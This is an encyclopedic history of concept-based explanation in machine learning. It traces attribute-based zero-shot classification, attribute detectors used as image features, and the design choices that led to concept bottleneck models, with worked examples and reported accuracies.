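# History of concept-based explanation, from semantic attributes to concept bottleneck models

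## Concepts, attributes and where a classifier can use them

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that explains a model's decisions in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped" or "has a curved beak". Some methods search a trained model for signs of these properties. Others build the model to estimate the properties first and then reach its answer from those estimates alone. The research began in computer vision around 2007 and has since spread to text, medical images and language models, though most of its test cases still come from image classification. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) reviewed the papers published between 2017 and July 2023 and sorted the methods into nine categories. Much of the disagreement behind this variety is about where the properties should come from and where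 in the model they belong.

### Classifiers, labels and activations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. A bird classifier takes a photograph and returns a species. Its developers collect training data, which are inputs that people have already paired with the right answers, called labels. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so no one has to write the rules by hand. Caltech-UCSD Birds (usually called CUB), a dataset that recurs throughout this history, contains 11,788 photographs, each labeled as one of 200 species.

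An ordinary classifier can return only the classes that appeared in its training data. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues pointed out that labelling examples for tens of thousands of objects takes a lot of effort. Much of the early research on named properties aimed to avoid this effort through zero-shot classification, which assigns inputs to classes without any labelled examples of them.

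Since about 2012 most image classifiers have been neural networks, which compute their answers in stages called layers, each made up of units. Typically, a unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The first layer takes in pixels, and the last puts out a score for each species. Ordinary training sets the weights by their effect on those final scores. It doesn't tie units in the middle layers to named properties, so one unit may respond to beaks and another to some mixture of beaks, twigs and blue sky.

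### Two words for one thing

A concept is a property that people can name and that many inputs share. Computer vision researchers have called such properties "attributes" since about 2007. *Learning Visual Attributes*, by Ferrari and Zisserman, used the word for visual qualities such as "red", "striped" or "spotted". *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) widened it to parts ("has head"), shapes ("is cylindrical") and materials ("is furry"). *Visual Attributes* (Feris, Lampert and Parikh, 2017) gives the definition that became standard, describing an attribute as a mid-level semantic property that categories share. "Mid-level" places it between the pixels and the class name, and "semantic" means that a person can understand it. Attributes are useful in practice because categories share them. Unlike "zebra", which names a single class, "striped" fits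 zebras, tigers and shirts, so a stripe detector that learned from tigers has some chance of working on a zebra.

Psychologists and computational linguists used the words differently. For them, a concept is a thing, such as a bear or an eggplant, and its attributes are what one can say about it. *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes* (Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata, 2013) follows this usage: "bear" is a concept and "has claws" is one of its attributes. Researchers who wanted to explain neural networks then began using "concept" for the property. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict the bird attributes that come with CUB, and called those attributes concepts. It presented the design as a return to a classic idea, and *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) likewise treats the newer term as a name for a longer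 line of attribute-based methods.

Some authors define "concept" more broadly. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that covers any kind of abstraction, including whole objects and ideas. They list four types: properties that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that a network has formed, typical examples or parts of examples, and phrases from a text description of a class. A cluster of green birds inside a network is already a concept under this definition, but under the narrower one it is only a candidate until people can say what its members have in common.

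### One crow, two kinds of label

Training a detector for black wings requires labels for black wings as well as for species. There are two ways to supply these attribute labels, and the difference matters for almost every later argument about what these systems have learned.

A class-level label applies to a whole species, so if crows have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings: yes". An instance-level label records what is visible in a single photograph. If a branch hides both of a crow's wings, the class-level label is still "yes", but an annotator labeling what the photograph shows would not mark the wings as black.

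Koh and colleagues used class-level labels for CUB. They had annotations for individual photographs but found them noisy, so they took a majority vote. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Farhadi and colleagues labelled individual objects, so they could record that a particular bird had no visible tail, but even the experts among their annotators agreed with one another only 84.3% of the time. Silberer and colleagues labelled whole nouns, and some of the attributes weren't visible in the photographs. A plum has a pit, for example, but most of their photographs showed only the outside of the fruit, so they kept the attribute and added a tag for lack of evidence.

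Class-level labels are clean, and few are needed. Describing 200 species with 112 attributes takes 22,400 labels, whereas labelling every photograph separately takes about 1.3 million. But class-level labels also remove all variation within a species, so knowing that a bird is a crow determines all its concept labels. A network could in principle score perfectly on "black wings" by recognising crows from their heads. Instance-level labels make that shortcut harder. In the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues also studied, radiologists had assessed each image, and two knees with the same grade of arthritis can differ in their bone spurs.

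### Notation

A few letters, which follow Koh and colleagues, make the different designs easy to compare. The input is *x*, for example the pixels of a photograph. The concept vector *c* holds one number for each of *k* concepts; in their experiments *k* was 112 for the birds and 10 for the knees. The label is *y*. A concept predictor *g* goes from *x* to *c*, and a label predictor *f* goes from *c* to *y*. A hat marks a prediction as opposed to a true value:

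ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Palatucci and colleagues give a small example with five yes-or-no questions about an animal: does it have fur, does it have a tail, can it breathe underwater, does it eat meat, and does it move slowly? A dog has the concept vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Given a picture of a dog, *g* should produce five numbers close to these, and *f* can then search a table of animals for the one with the nearest vector.

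Task accuracy is how often ŷ is right, and concept accuracy is how often the entries of ĉ are right. One can be high while the other is low. A short list of attributes limits what any *f* can do, however good the detectors are. Farhadi and colleagues removed errors in *g* by giving a simple classifier the attribute labels that people had assigned to objects from twenty classes, and it identified the class with only 74% accuracy. Their list of 64 attributes did not contain enough information to separate a cat from a dog in every case.

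### Where the property lists came from

Psychologists described categories by lists of properties long before computer vision researchers did. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday objects, with a minute and a half for each object. The objects came from six categories, such as furniture and fruit, with twenty members in each. In four categories a single attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. The members of a category were linked by many properties that some shared and others lacked. Later psychologists gathered larger sets of such lists, called feature norms. The McRae norms of 2005 cover 541 nouns and 2,524 distinct properties. In computer vision, Farhadi and colleagues credited their notion of an attribute to the psychological literature on concepts and categories. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling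 (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, took 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal from a 1991 norming study, and Silberer and colleagues started from the visual properties in the McRae norms. Work based on these lists inherited their gaps. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) observe in *Seeing What Tastes Good* that people write down what strikes them and what is easy to put into words. The norms therefore list teeth as a property of tigers but not of cats.

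### Four choices

Someone has to name the concepts. For the knee X-rays, the names came from the criteria radiologists already use for grading. Farhadi and colleagues drew up their own list and paid crowd workers to apply it. Other researchers have mined descriptions from Wikipedia and, more recently, used language models. Oneata and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o decide which of 278 attributes are common traits of each of 1,854 objects. Researchers can also start without names, let an algorithm group similar activations, and then look for what the members of each group have in common. These groups stay closer to the network's own workings than a list from experts does, but they may be impossible to name. An expert list has a known meaning but covers only what the experts thought of.

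Researchers can fix the concepts before training or look for them afterwards. A post-hoc explanation takes a model trained without regard to explanation and relates its activations or outputs to concepts. A model that is interpretable by design has the concepts built into its structure. Poeta and colleagues note that post-hoc methods are the only option when one cannot alter the model, and that they do not reduce its accuracy. Their main drawback is that they do not guarantee that the model uses the concepts. "By design" is a weaker claim here than in the rest of the literature on explainable AI, where it usually refers to decision trees or linear models that a person can read from end to end. In a concept model *f* may be that simple, but *g* is generally a deep network, so a person can see which concepts led to the label without knowing what in the image led to the concepts.

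A model may also predict concepts without depending on them. Suppose a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" the model has reported is only a flaw in the image, and sets that entry of ĉ to zero. If the model has the form x → c → y, the correction goes through *f* and can change the grade. If one network predicts concepts and label side by side, c ← x → y, the correction has no effect on the grade. In a third arrangement, *f* receives both the concepts and the original input, (x, c) → y. The correction can then change the grade, but evidence of the supposed spur can still reach the label through the original input. Koh and colleagues made this argument for forcing the whole decision through the concepts. The drawback, which the 74% figure illustrates, is that the model should not be able to use anything the concept list leaves out.

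The hardest disagreements are about evidence. High task accuracy is easy to measure but is weak evidence about the concepts. Concept accuracy is more relevant, but it depends on which properties happen to occur together in the data. Farhadi and colleagues described a "wheel" detector trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains. All the wheels in such data have metal around them, so the detector may have learned to respond to metal, and the error would show up only on something like a wooden carriage. Koh and colleagues concede the same weakness in their own measure. More demanding tests separate properties that usually occur together, or change a concept's value and check whether the predicted label changes. Finding out whether any of this helps the person who reads the explanation requires separate experiments with people.

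### Timeline

- 2007: Ferrari and Zisserman trained a model to recognise attributes such as "red" and "striped" in photographs.
- 2008: Hugo Larochelle and colleagues showed, under the name zero-data learning, that a system could predict classes missing from its training set.
- 2009: Lampert and colleagues used attributes to recognise animals without training pictures of them, while Farhadi and colleagues used them to describe unfamiliar objects.
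- 2013: Silberer and colleagues combined the outputs of attribute classifiers with models of word meaning learned from text.
- 2017: Feris and colleagues reported that the best zero-shot methods relied on attributes, often together with word embeddings, which are vectors that place words of similar use near each other.
- 2017: David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, a post-hoc method that matches single units of a trained network to named concepts.
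- 2018: Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV, a post-hoc method that estimates how far a concept of the user's choice influences a class.
- 2020: Koh and colleagues gave the name "concept bottleneck model" to networks that predict named concepts first and the label from those predictions alone.
- 2023: Several research groups built concept layers on vision-language models, which can score how well any phrase fits an image, and so removed the need to label concepts by hand.
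- 2023: Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a language model, splitting its activations into a large set of learned directions without any concept labels.
- 2026: Kazmierczak and colleagues reported that concept scores from vision-language models still do not reliably match their names, with "tail" scoring high on photographs that show only a cat's face.

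## Recognising unseen animals and objects from attribute lists, 2008–2013

Early research on named attributes concentrated on zero-shot classification because labelled pictures were scarce. Lampert and colleagues observed in 2009 that researchers had collected labelled pictures for very few of the world's tens of thousands of kinds of object. An ordinary classifier learns a separate set of weights for each class, so pictures of similar classes don't help it recognise a class that has no labelled pictures.

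Attribute detectors trained on some classes can work on others, so detectors for hooves and stripes can be trained on labelled pictures of other animals and then used to recognise zebras. The pictures can even come from a collection made for another purpose. Adding a new class then takes only a one-line description, with no further training. Most people can write that line because it requires only common knowledge about the animal. Palatucci and colleagues compared the idea to speech recognition, where a program learns a small set of basic sounds and then recognises words it has never heard by using a dictionary that lists the sounds in each word.

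Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio had already stated the general problem in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (2008), calling it zero-data learning. They tested it on two character-recognition problems and a ranking problem from drug discovery. In the longer term, they hoped for an agent that would receive a problem's specification before attempting it, with few or no examples. In the 2009 papers, the specification was a list of properties that people can name.

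### How many wrong answers a description can survive

Palatucci and colleagues called such a list, like the five answers for a dog in the earlier example, a "semantic output code". To train the predictor *g*, the developer replaces the class label on each training example with that class's row in a table of these codes. The function *f* searches the same table for the nearest match. The method is only worth using if the table also includes classes that have no training examples.

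How many mistakes *g* can make depends on how crowded the table is. A class whose row differs from every other row in many places can survive several wrong answers. If two rows differ in a single place, one wrong answer is enough to confuse them. To make this precise, let R(z) be the fraction of classes whose rows differ from the predicted list in at most z places. With n classes in the table, the probability that at least one of them lies that close is

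G(z) = 1 − (1 − R(z))ⁿ

Palatucci and colleagues took the largest number of mistakes τ for which G(τ) stays within a chosen risk γ. If *g* makes no more than τ mistakes, *f* finds the right class with probability at least 1 − γ. With k questions in the list, each detector can then afford an error rate of τ/k. Standard learning theory gives the number of training examples M that a linear detector with d inputs needs to reach that rate with probability 1 − δ:

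M ≥ (k/τ) · [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13k/τ)]

The probability of naming an unseen class correctly is (1 − δ)ᵏ · B · (1 − γ), where B is the probability that k such detectors make at most τ mistakes in total.

Suppose there are 100 questions, the class can still be identified after ten mistakes, γ is 0.05 and δ is 0.001. The three factors are then 0.905, 0.583 and 0.95, and their product is about 0.50, which would be very good for a table with hundreds of classes. But with 500 inputs the formula requires a few hundred thousand training examples, and Palatucci and colleagues had scans for 60 words in their experiment. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what helps, such as rows that lie far apart, than for predicting how well a real system will perform.

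Palatucci and colleagues tried to tell from a brain scan which word a person was thinking about. Nine people looked at 60 nouns, each with a small line drawing, and thought about the properties of the thing while a scanner recorded activity at about 20,000 points in the brain. To fill in the attribute table, online workers answered 218 questions about each noun, such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?", on a scale from 1 to 5. A linear model learned to predict these answers from the scans for 58 of the words, then had to decide which of the other two words went with each of the remaining scans. It was right 80.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried a table built automatically from a very large collection of text, in which each noun's row recorded how often it appeared near each of 5,000 common words. With that table, the model was right 69.7% of the time.

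Finding the right word among 941 nouns was much harder. With the workers' answers, the model ranked the right word first in 26 of 540 attempts, where guessing would succeed less than once. Many of its mistakes were close. For one person's "celery" scan, its first four choices were beet, artichoke, grape and cabbage. It did worst when choosing between the new word and the 59 training words, picking the new word only 12 times in 540, where chance would give 9. Palatucci and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards the answers for the training words.

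### Direct attribute prediction

Lampert and colleagues used the same two stages for photographs, but worked with probabilities instead of looking for the nearest row. Their main method, direct attribute prediction, has four steps:

1. Train one classifier per attribute on photographs of the seen classes. The labels are class-level, so every horse counts as hooved.
2. Run all the classifiers on the new photograph. Each returns a probability that its attribute is present.
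3. Read the row of each unseen class from the table. Where the row has a 1, take the classifier's probability. Where it has a 0, take one minus that probability.
4. Divide each of these numbers by how common that value is among the training classes, multiply the results together, and choose the class with the largest product.

In symbols, as Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write it, the method chooses the class *y* with the largest value of

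∏ₘ p(aₘ | x) / p(aₘ)

where aₘ is the value of attribute m in the row for *y*.

The division comes from Bayes' rule. Each class has one row, so the probability of the class given the photograph is p(y) · p(a | x) / p(a), where a is the whole row. Lampert and colleagues treated all unseen classes as equally likely beforehand, which removes p(y) from the comparison. They also assumed that attributes are independent, which turns p(a | x) and p(a) into products over single attributes. Dividing by p(a) gives rare attributes more weight. If 4 of 40 training animals are striped, a score of 0.9 for "striped" contributes a factor of 9, but if 20 are, it contributes 1.8.

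Suppose that each attribute is present in half the training classes. The divisors are then the same for every class and can be ignored. A photograph scores 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "hooved" and 0.1 for "aquatic", and there are three unseen animals to choose from:

| Class and row | Striped | Hooved | Aquatic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Tiger (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
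| Whale (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The method predicts "zebra". The zebra and tiger rows differ only in hooves, so zebra's four-to-one margin over tiger is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2.

To test the method, Lampert and colleagues collected 30,475 photographs of the 50 animals in their attribute table, a dataset they called Animals with Attributes. They trained the attribute classifiers on 40 of the animals and tested on the other ten. Direct attribute prediction chose the right animal 40.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary classification, which needs labelled photographs of the animals themselves, reached 65.9%. *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2013) extended the tests to two more datasets and again classified images without training pictures of the target classes.

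### Attributes that always occur together

The independence assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but animal attributes are rarely independent. Suppose the zebra is wading through a river. The scores for "striped" and "hooved" are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the water raises the score for "aquatic" to 0.9. The zebra's product is now 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 and the whale's is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018, so the answer is still "zebra". Suppose the table also has a fourth attribute, "swims", with a 1 for exactly the same animals as "aquatic". Its classifier learns from identical labels, so it also returns 0.9. The zebra's product drops to 0.0072 and the whale's to 0.0162, and the answer becomes "whale". The new attribute added no information, but the method counted it as independent evidence.

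*Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls the assumption that attributes are independent "generally incorrect" and lists several attempts to avoid it. One approach is to model the connections between attributes directly. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach Modeling Relationships between Attributes and Objects*, Wang and Ji proposed a model that learns which attributes occur together, both in general and for particular objects.

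Using fewer attributes can also improve accuracy. *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data* (2019) reports that direct attribute prediction averaged 46.23% accuracy with the full list of animal attributes, 71.88% with a selected 20, and 31.32% with only the attributes left out. With the full list, the method did especially badly on dolphins, because it labelled most sea animals "blue whale". It identified 1.6% of dolphins correctly with the full list and 72.7% with the selected 20. Double counting probably explains some of this improvement, but a shorter list can also help by leaving out attributes that the classifiers predict badly.

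### Indirect attribute prediction

Lampert and colleagues also tried a method without attribute classifiers. Indirect attribute prediction starts with an ordinary classifier for the seen classes and asks how much the new photograph looks like each of them. It then works out the attributes from the table:

p(aₘ | x) = Σₖ p(aₘ | yₖ) · p(yₖ | x)

Here yₖ is the k-th seen class, and p(aₘ | yₖ) is its table entry for attribute aₘ. The final choice among unseen classes uses the same product as before. One advantage is that anyone with an animal classifier can add an attribute by filling in one more column of the table.

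Suppose the seen animals are horses, skunks and dolphins, and the classifier gives a photograph of a zebra probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the skunk is striped, so "striped" gets 0.3. "Hooved" gets 0.6 from the horse, and "aquatic" gets 0.1 from the dolphin. The products are 0.162 for zebra, 0.108 for tiger and 0.028 for whale. Zebra still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin than with direct prediction. Because the probabilities of the seen animals have to add up to one, the method can't give both "striped" and "hooved" a high probability unless some training animal has both, whereas separate attribute classifiers can.

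This may partly explain why indirect prediction did worse, scoring 27.8% on the ten unseen animals. Lampert and colleagues found that it never predicted five of the ten. Abhishek Sinha later re-ran the method as a student exercise and added nine of the training animals to the possible answers. The first stage recognised these familiar animals correctly, but converting its result into attributes lost information, so the method sometimes ended up with a different animal.

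Lampert and colleagues limited the answers to unseen classes, which makes the task easier than in practice, where a photograph might show either a familiar animal or a new one. Xian and colleagues argue that tests should include both. They also point out that direct prediction trains its classifiers to get attributes right, although the goal is to get the class right. By 2017, methods that learn to match images directly with class descriptions, such as label embedding, outperformed both of the 2009 methods. Xian and colleagues kept the older two in their comparison because those had been the most widely used.

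### From naming to describing

Lampert and colleagues still judged success by whether a system gave the right name. Farhadi and colleagues wanted to make inferring attributes the central problem of recognition, with naming as only one of its uses. A system that has learned to map images directly to "horse" or "person" has no sensible output for a centaur, but one that detects attributes can at least report a head, legs and a torso. It can also report what is unusual about a familiar thing, such as spots on a dog, as people tend to do.

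Farhadi and colleagues trained their attribute classifiers on twenty kinds of object and tested them on twelve others, including wolves, centaurs and carriages. They chose new kinds that resembled the old ones but combined attributes differently, which made the test harder for a classifier that had learned a correlated property, such as metal instead of wheels. To reduce such errors, they used only image features that could separate members of the same class with and without the attribute. For "spots", they used features that distinguish spotted dogs from plain dogs, or spotted cats from plain cats.

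Their system could learn a new class from a list of attributes alone, for example that a goat has four legs, a face, horns and fur. It compared the attributes it detected in each image with these lists and chose the closest match. Its accuracy across twelve classes was 32.5%, compared with about 8% for guessing. A simple classifier that worked directly on image features needed about eight example photographs per class to do as well. Without the feature selection, accuracy from attribute lists was 25.2%.

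The other new ability was to report what was unusual about an individual object. When the system recognised an aeroplane but detected no wing, it could report the wing as missing from the view. Farhadi and colleagues checked 752 such reports by hand and found 68.2% of them correct. Reports of attributes that a class doesn't normally have were less reliable, with 47.3% of 951 correct. Some mistakes came from visual similarity, such as reporting a bicycle's handlebars as horns. Others reflected something real beside the object, so a report of "leaf" on a bird might mean that the bird was in a tree. Without feature selection, the two figures were again much lower, at 54.8% and 24.5%.

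The 64 named attributes also couldn't always tell a cat from a dog, so Farhadi and colleagues added 1,000 unnamed "discriminative attributes". An algorithm randomly chose one to five classes or attributes for each side of a comparison, such as cats against dogs. It then trained a classifier to tell the two sides apart using only certain image features, such as texture or colour. Farhadi and colleagues generated tens of thousands of these comparisons and kept 1,000 that the classifiers could predict well on separate validation images. At best, such an attribute can be described by a statement like "cats and dogs have it but sheep and horses don't".

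These unnamed attributes, which no one could put into words, contributed most to telling classes apart. A classifier using only the named attributes needed almost 100 photographs per class to match the 32.5% from descriptions, while one using both kinds needed three. The unnamed attributes alone did about as well as both kinds together. When the task was to name familiar objects, a classifier using both kinds reached 59.4%, compared with 58.5% for one using image features directly and about 56% for one using only named attributes. So Farhadi and colleagues had good evidence that named attributes let a system do new things, but little sign that they helped it name familiar objects.

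### Relative attributes

All these methods describe a class with yes-or-no answers, but many attributes don't fit that form. Some people would call a faint smile "smiling" and others wouldn't, so their labels conflict. *Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) argued that people agree much more easily on comparisons. People who disagree about whether the actor Hugh Laurie is smiling in one photograph can still agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in another.

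Yes-or-no answers can also give different classes identical descriptions. Parikh and Grauman used a set of outdoor scenes with eight categories and six attributes, such as "natural" and "open". In the yes-or-no table, tall buildings, city centres and streets share one row, and coasts, mountains and open country share another. Direct attribute prediction can't separate classes that share a row, however good its attribute classifiers are. Ranking the categories on each attribute reveals the differences. For example, streets show more perspective than city centres, and tall buildings show more than either.

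For each attribute, Parikh and Grauman trained a function that gives every image a score, r(x) = w · x, where x is a list of image features and w a list of learned weights. The training data are pairs of images. If the first image shows more of the attribute than the second, its score should be higher, and if the two show about the same amount, their scores should be close. Finding weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible is computationally hard, so the method allows violations but penalises larger ones more.

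Parikh and Grauman compared the ranking functions with ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, whose confidence scores could also be used to order images, for example by giving a broad smile a higher score than a faint one. They used both methods to predict which of two new images showed more of an attribute. The ranking functions were right for 89% of the pairs of scenes and 82% of the pairs of faces, compared with 80% and 67% for the classifier scores. An ordinary classifier is trained only to separate images that have an attribute from images that don't, so training doesn't fix the order of the images within each group.

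A person can then describe a new class by comparing it with familiar ones, for example as furrier than a giraffe but less furry than a rabbit. The method places the new class halfway between the two animals' average scores for furriness. If the description gives only a lower or upper limit, the method places the class beyond that limit by the typical gap between neighbouring classes. It represents each class as a bell-shaped distribution around its average scores and assigns an image to the class that makes the image's scores most likely.

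In most of the zero-shot tests, this approach was more accurate than direct attribute prediction, and it lost less accuracy when the descriptions of new classes mentioned fewer attributes. Its advantage over a version based on classifier scores disappeared when only three of the eight classes were familiar, because there were then few classes to compare a new one with. The tests were also small. The face data covered eight people, and one colleague made all the comparisons for both datasets.

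Parikh and Grauman also tested whether the descriptions meant anything to people. They showed 18 volunteers a description that used three attributes and asked which of three images it fitted. Volunteers who read relative descriptions picked the right image as their first choice 48% of the time. Those who read yes-or-no descriptions did so 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, even though Parikh and Grauman had added example images to show what each attribute meant.

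## Named concepts as general-purpose image features before 2020

Attribute detectors can also help with classes that have plenty of labelled pictures, because their scores can serve as features, the numbers that a classifier or search program takes as input. In the 2000s most features were "low-level", meaning that researchers wrote formulas to count edges in each direction or record the colours in each part of an image. Several groups instead ran a large set of concept detectors on every image and gave the list of scores to an ordinary classifier. They expected the scores to describe any image well, even images unrelated to the detectors' original purpose.

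### Concept scores for video search

Searching video archives was an early use of named concepts. According to *Semantic Representation, Search and Mining of Multimedia Content* (Natsev, Naphade and Smith), most media databases relied on low-level features or on notes added by hand. The newer alternative was to detect concepts such as "indoor", "outdoor", "face" and "people" automatically. *Method and apparatus for content representation and retrieval in concept model space* (Naphade, Natsev and Smith, 2006), a patent from IBM, where all three worked, describes a way to store the results. Each clip gets a "model vector", a list of numbers that give the confidence that each concept applies. A clip of a street protest might score 0.9 for "outdoor", 0.8 for "people" and 0.1 for "indoor", and a program can find similar clips by comparing these lists. Some detectors are much less reliable than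 others, which the confidence scores alone don't show, so *Validity-weighted model vector-based retrieval of video* (Smith, Lin and colleagues, 2004) also took each detector's reliability into account.

The best-known list of concepts for such systems was the Large Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia (LSCOM). According to *Classemes* (Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon, 2014), its compilers looked for concepts that were useful, observable and feasible to detect automatically. The June 2006 version had 2,832 distinct concepts. Teams in TRECVID, a series of video search evaluations, used the list.

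In 2007, Ferrari and Zisserman also wanted attributes to help with search, so that people could look for a spotted skirt and not just any skirt. Their method splits an image into segments of uniform colour or texture and treats an attribute as a repeated pattern of segments. For "red", single segments of the right colour are enough. "Striped" requires pairs of segments that are long, fairly straight, adjacent and nearly parallel, in any two colours.

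Ferrari and Zisserman trained their system to recognise four colours and three patterns, mostly using pictures from web searches. For each colour, they used the 14 pictures on the first page of Google's image results, although 21% to 36% of them had nothing to do with that colour. The algorithm selected whatever best separated these pictures from the results of other searches. White covered most of the area in the "red" pictures, but it was also common in the other search results, so the algorithm correctly picked red. The trained red and yellow detectors were over 90% accurate at determining whether a new picture contained their colour.

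### Faces

Kumar, Belhumeur and Nayar (2008), in *FaceTracer*, built a search engine for faces by running attribute classifiers on pictures from the internet and storing the results in a database. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used such classifiers to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Existing programs for this task made seemingly avoidable mistakes, such as confusing men with women or young people with old.

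The new system computed low-level features from regions such as the eyes and mouth, then used them to score each face on 65 attributes, including "male", "round jaw" and "eyeglasses". A final classifier compared the two lists of scores. If one attribute scores *a* on the first face and *b* on the second, the final classifier receives two numbers:

|a − b| · g((a + b)/2) and a · b · g((a + b)/2)

The difference |a − b| is small when the scores are close, and the product a · b is positive when both faces fall on the same side of the yes-or-no boundary. Scores of 0.4 and 0.3 give a difference of 0.1 and a product of 0.12, while 0.4 and −0.3 give 0.7 and −0.12. The weight g, a bell curve centred on zero, gives more influence to scores near the boundary, because training optimises the classifiers to separate examples there.

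To train the attribute classifiers, Kumar and colleagues paid online workers to label faces and kept a label only if three workers agreed. They collected over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 95% for "smiling" to 64% for "wavy hair".

Many differences between faces are hard to put into words, so Kumar and colleagues also trained "simile" classifiers. Each one learned to distinguish one region of a reference person's face, such as the nose, from the same region of other people's faces. The researchers used 60 reference people and eight regions. Training required photographs of people whose identity was known, but no attribute labels.

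Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection taken in uncontrolled conditions. Attributes alone gave 83.6% accuracy, similes alone 84.1%, and the two together 85.3%. The combined system made 31.7% fewer errors than the previous best method, which used carefully designed low-level features and was about 78.5% accurate. People scored 99.2% on the same pairs, and 94.3% when the faces were blacked out and only the surroundings were visible. The surroundings were hidden from the system, so its improvement can't have come from them.

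### Classemes

In *Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes* (2010), Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon wanted to let a user search a large collection for any kind of object by supplying a few example pictures. The most accurate classifiers of the time were too slow for this because they compared images using many kinds of low-level features, so Torresani and colleagues did the slow computation in advance. They took 2,659 concepts from LSCOM, downloaded the top 150 image search results for each without checking them, and trained one of the slow classifiers per concept. They then described every image by its scores from these classifiers, which they called classemes. A simple linear classifier could learn a new kind of object from these scores.

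On Caltech256, a benchmark with 256 kinds of object, the classeme approach reached 36% accuracy with 30 training pictures per class, more than twice the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the low-level features directly. The slow classifier reached 42%, but with five pictures per class it took more than 23 hours to train, compared with about nine minutes for the classeme version. Reducing each score to a yes or no cut an image's description to under 200 bytes and lowered accuracy by only two to four percentage points.

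Torresani and colleagues didn't expect the names of classemes to be accurate. They assumed that the "swimmer" classifier responds mostly to the texture of water and the "bomber plane" classifier partly to the plane's curved nose. They suggested that the "walking" classifier might really detect an upside-down V outdoors. Together, "body of water", "bomber plane", "swimmer" and "walking" could therefore help recognise a duck. Their results are good evidence that concept detectors make useful features, but not that they detect the concepts they are named after.

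*Meta-Class Features for Large-Scale Object Categorization on a Budget* (Bergamo and Torresani, 2012) replaced the LSCOM concepts with groups of classes chosen because a classifier could easily learn them. Linear classifiers using these groups outperformed the best known method on Caltech256. Like the unnamed attributes of Farhadi and colleagues, this result gave researchers who only wanted accuracy little reason to require named concepts.

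### Object Bank

Classeme scores describe a whole image and don't record where objects are. In *Object Bank* (2010), Li, Su and colleagues used detectors that search for an object at different places and sizes. They argued that a living room and a bedroom have similar textures and differ mainly in their objects and how these are arranged. They chose 200 objects, including sky and water, that were common in four large image collections, and trained each detector on 100 to 200 images with the object's position marked.

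To describe an image, the system runs every detector at 12 sizes. It then splits the image into four parts and also into 16, which makes 21 areas including the whole image. For each object and size, it records the strongest response in each area, which gives tens of thousands of numbers per image. An ordinary linear classifier uses them to name the scene.

Object Bank's advantage depended on the kind of scene. On 67 kinds of indoor scene, it reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 26% for the best earlier result. On eight sports it scored 76.3% against 73.4%, and on 15 mostly simpler kinds of scene it roughly matched the best method, at 80.9% against 81.1%. On Caltech256 it scored 39%, against 36% for classemes.

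To test whether the detectors' training mattered, Li and colleagues gave detectors of the same structure random weights, and accuracy on the sports scenes fell clearly. They also gave a classifier the true list of objects in each picture. It identified nine kinds of scene with 90% accuracy, so better detectors could have improved the results considerably. The classifier's weights were also fairly easy to interpret. When the researchers made it rely on few objects, it gave "sailboat" and "sky" high weights for sailing scenes.

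### Why end-to-end networks replaced them

In all these systems, training the final classifier left the earlier stages unchanged. If a detector discarded information the final task needed, the classifier couldn't recover it. Torresani and colleagues expected to lose some accuracy for this reason. Their detectors had learned to recognise LSCOM concepts, whereas the slow classifier could adapt to the 256 classes in the test. This difference is consistent with the slow classifier's lead of 42% to 36%.

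End-to-end training removes this restriction by adjusting every layer of a network to reduce errors on the final task. After 2012, large networks trained this way on millions of labelled pictures became standard for image recognition. Activations from their middle layers also replaced concept scores as general-purpose features. A developer could take a network trained on one set of classes, record a few thousand activations for each new image, and train a simple classifier on them without choosing or labelling concepts.

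Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, compared network activations with verbal descriptions on one benchmark, COCO, where the task is to find which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. The measure was mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every kind of object, all photographs containing it rank above all photographs without it. A simple classifier scored 61.1 when it used 4,096 activations from a trained network and 56.0 when it received only a description of the image in words.

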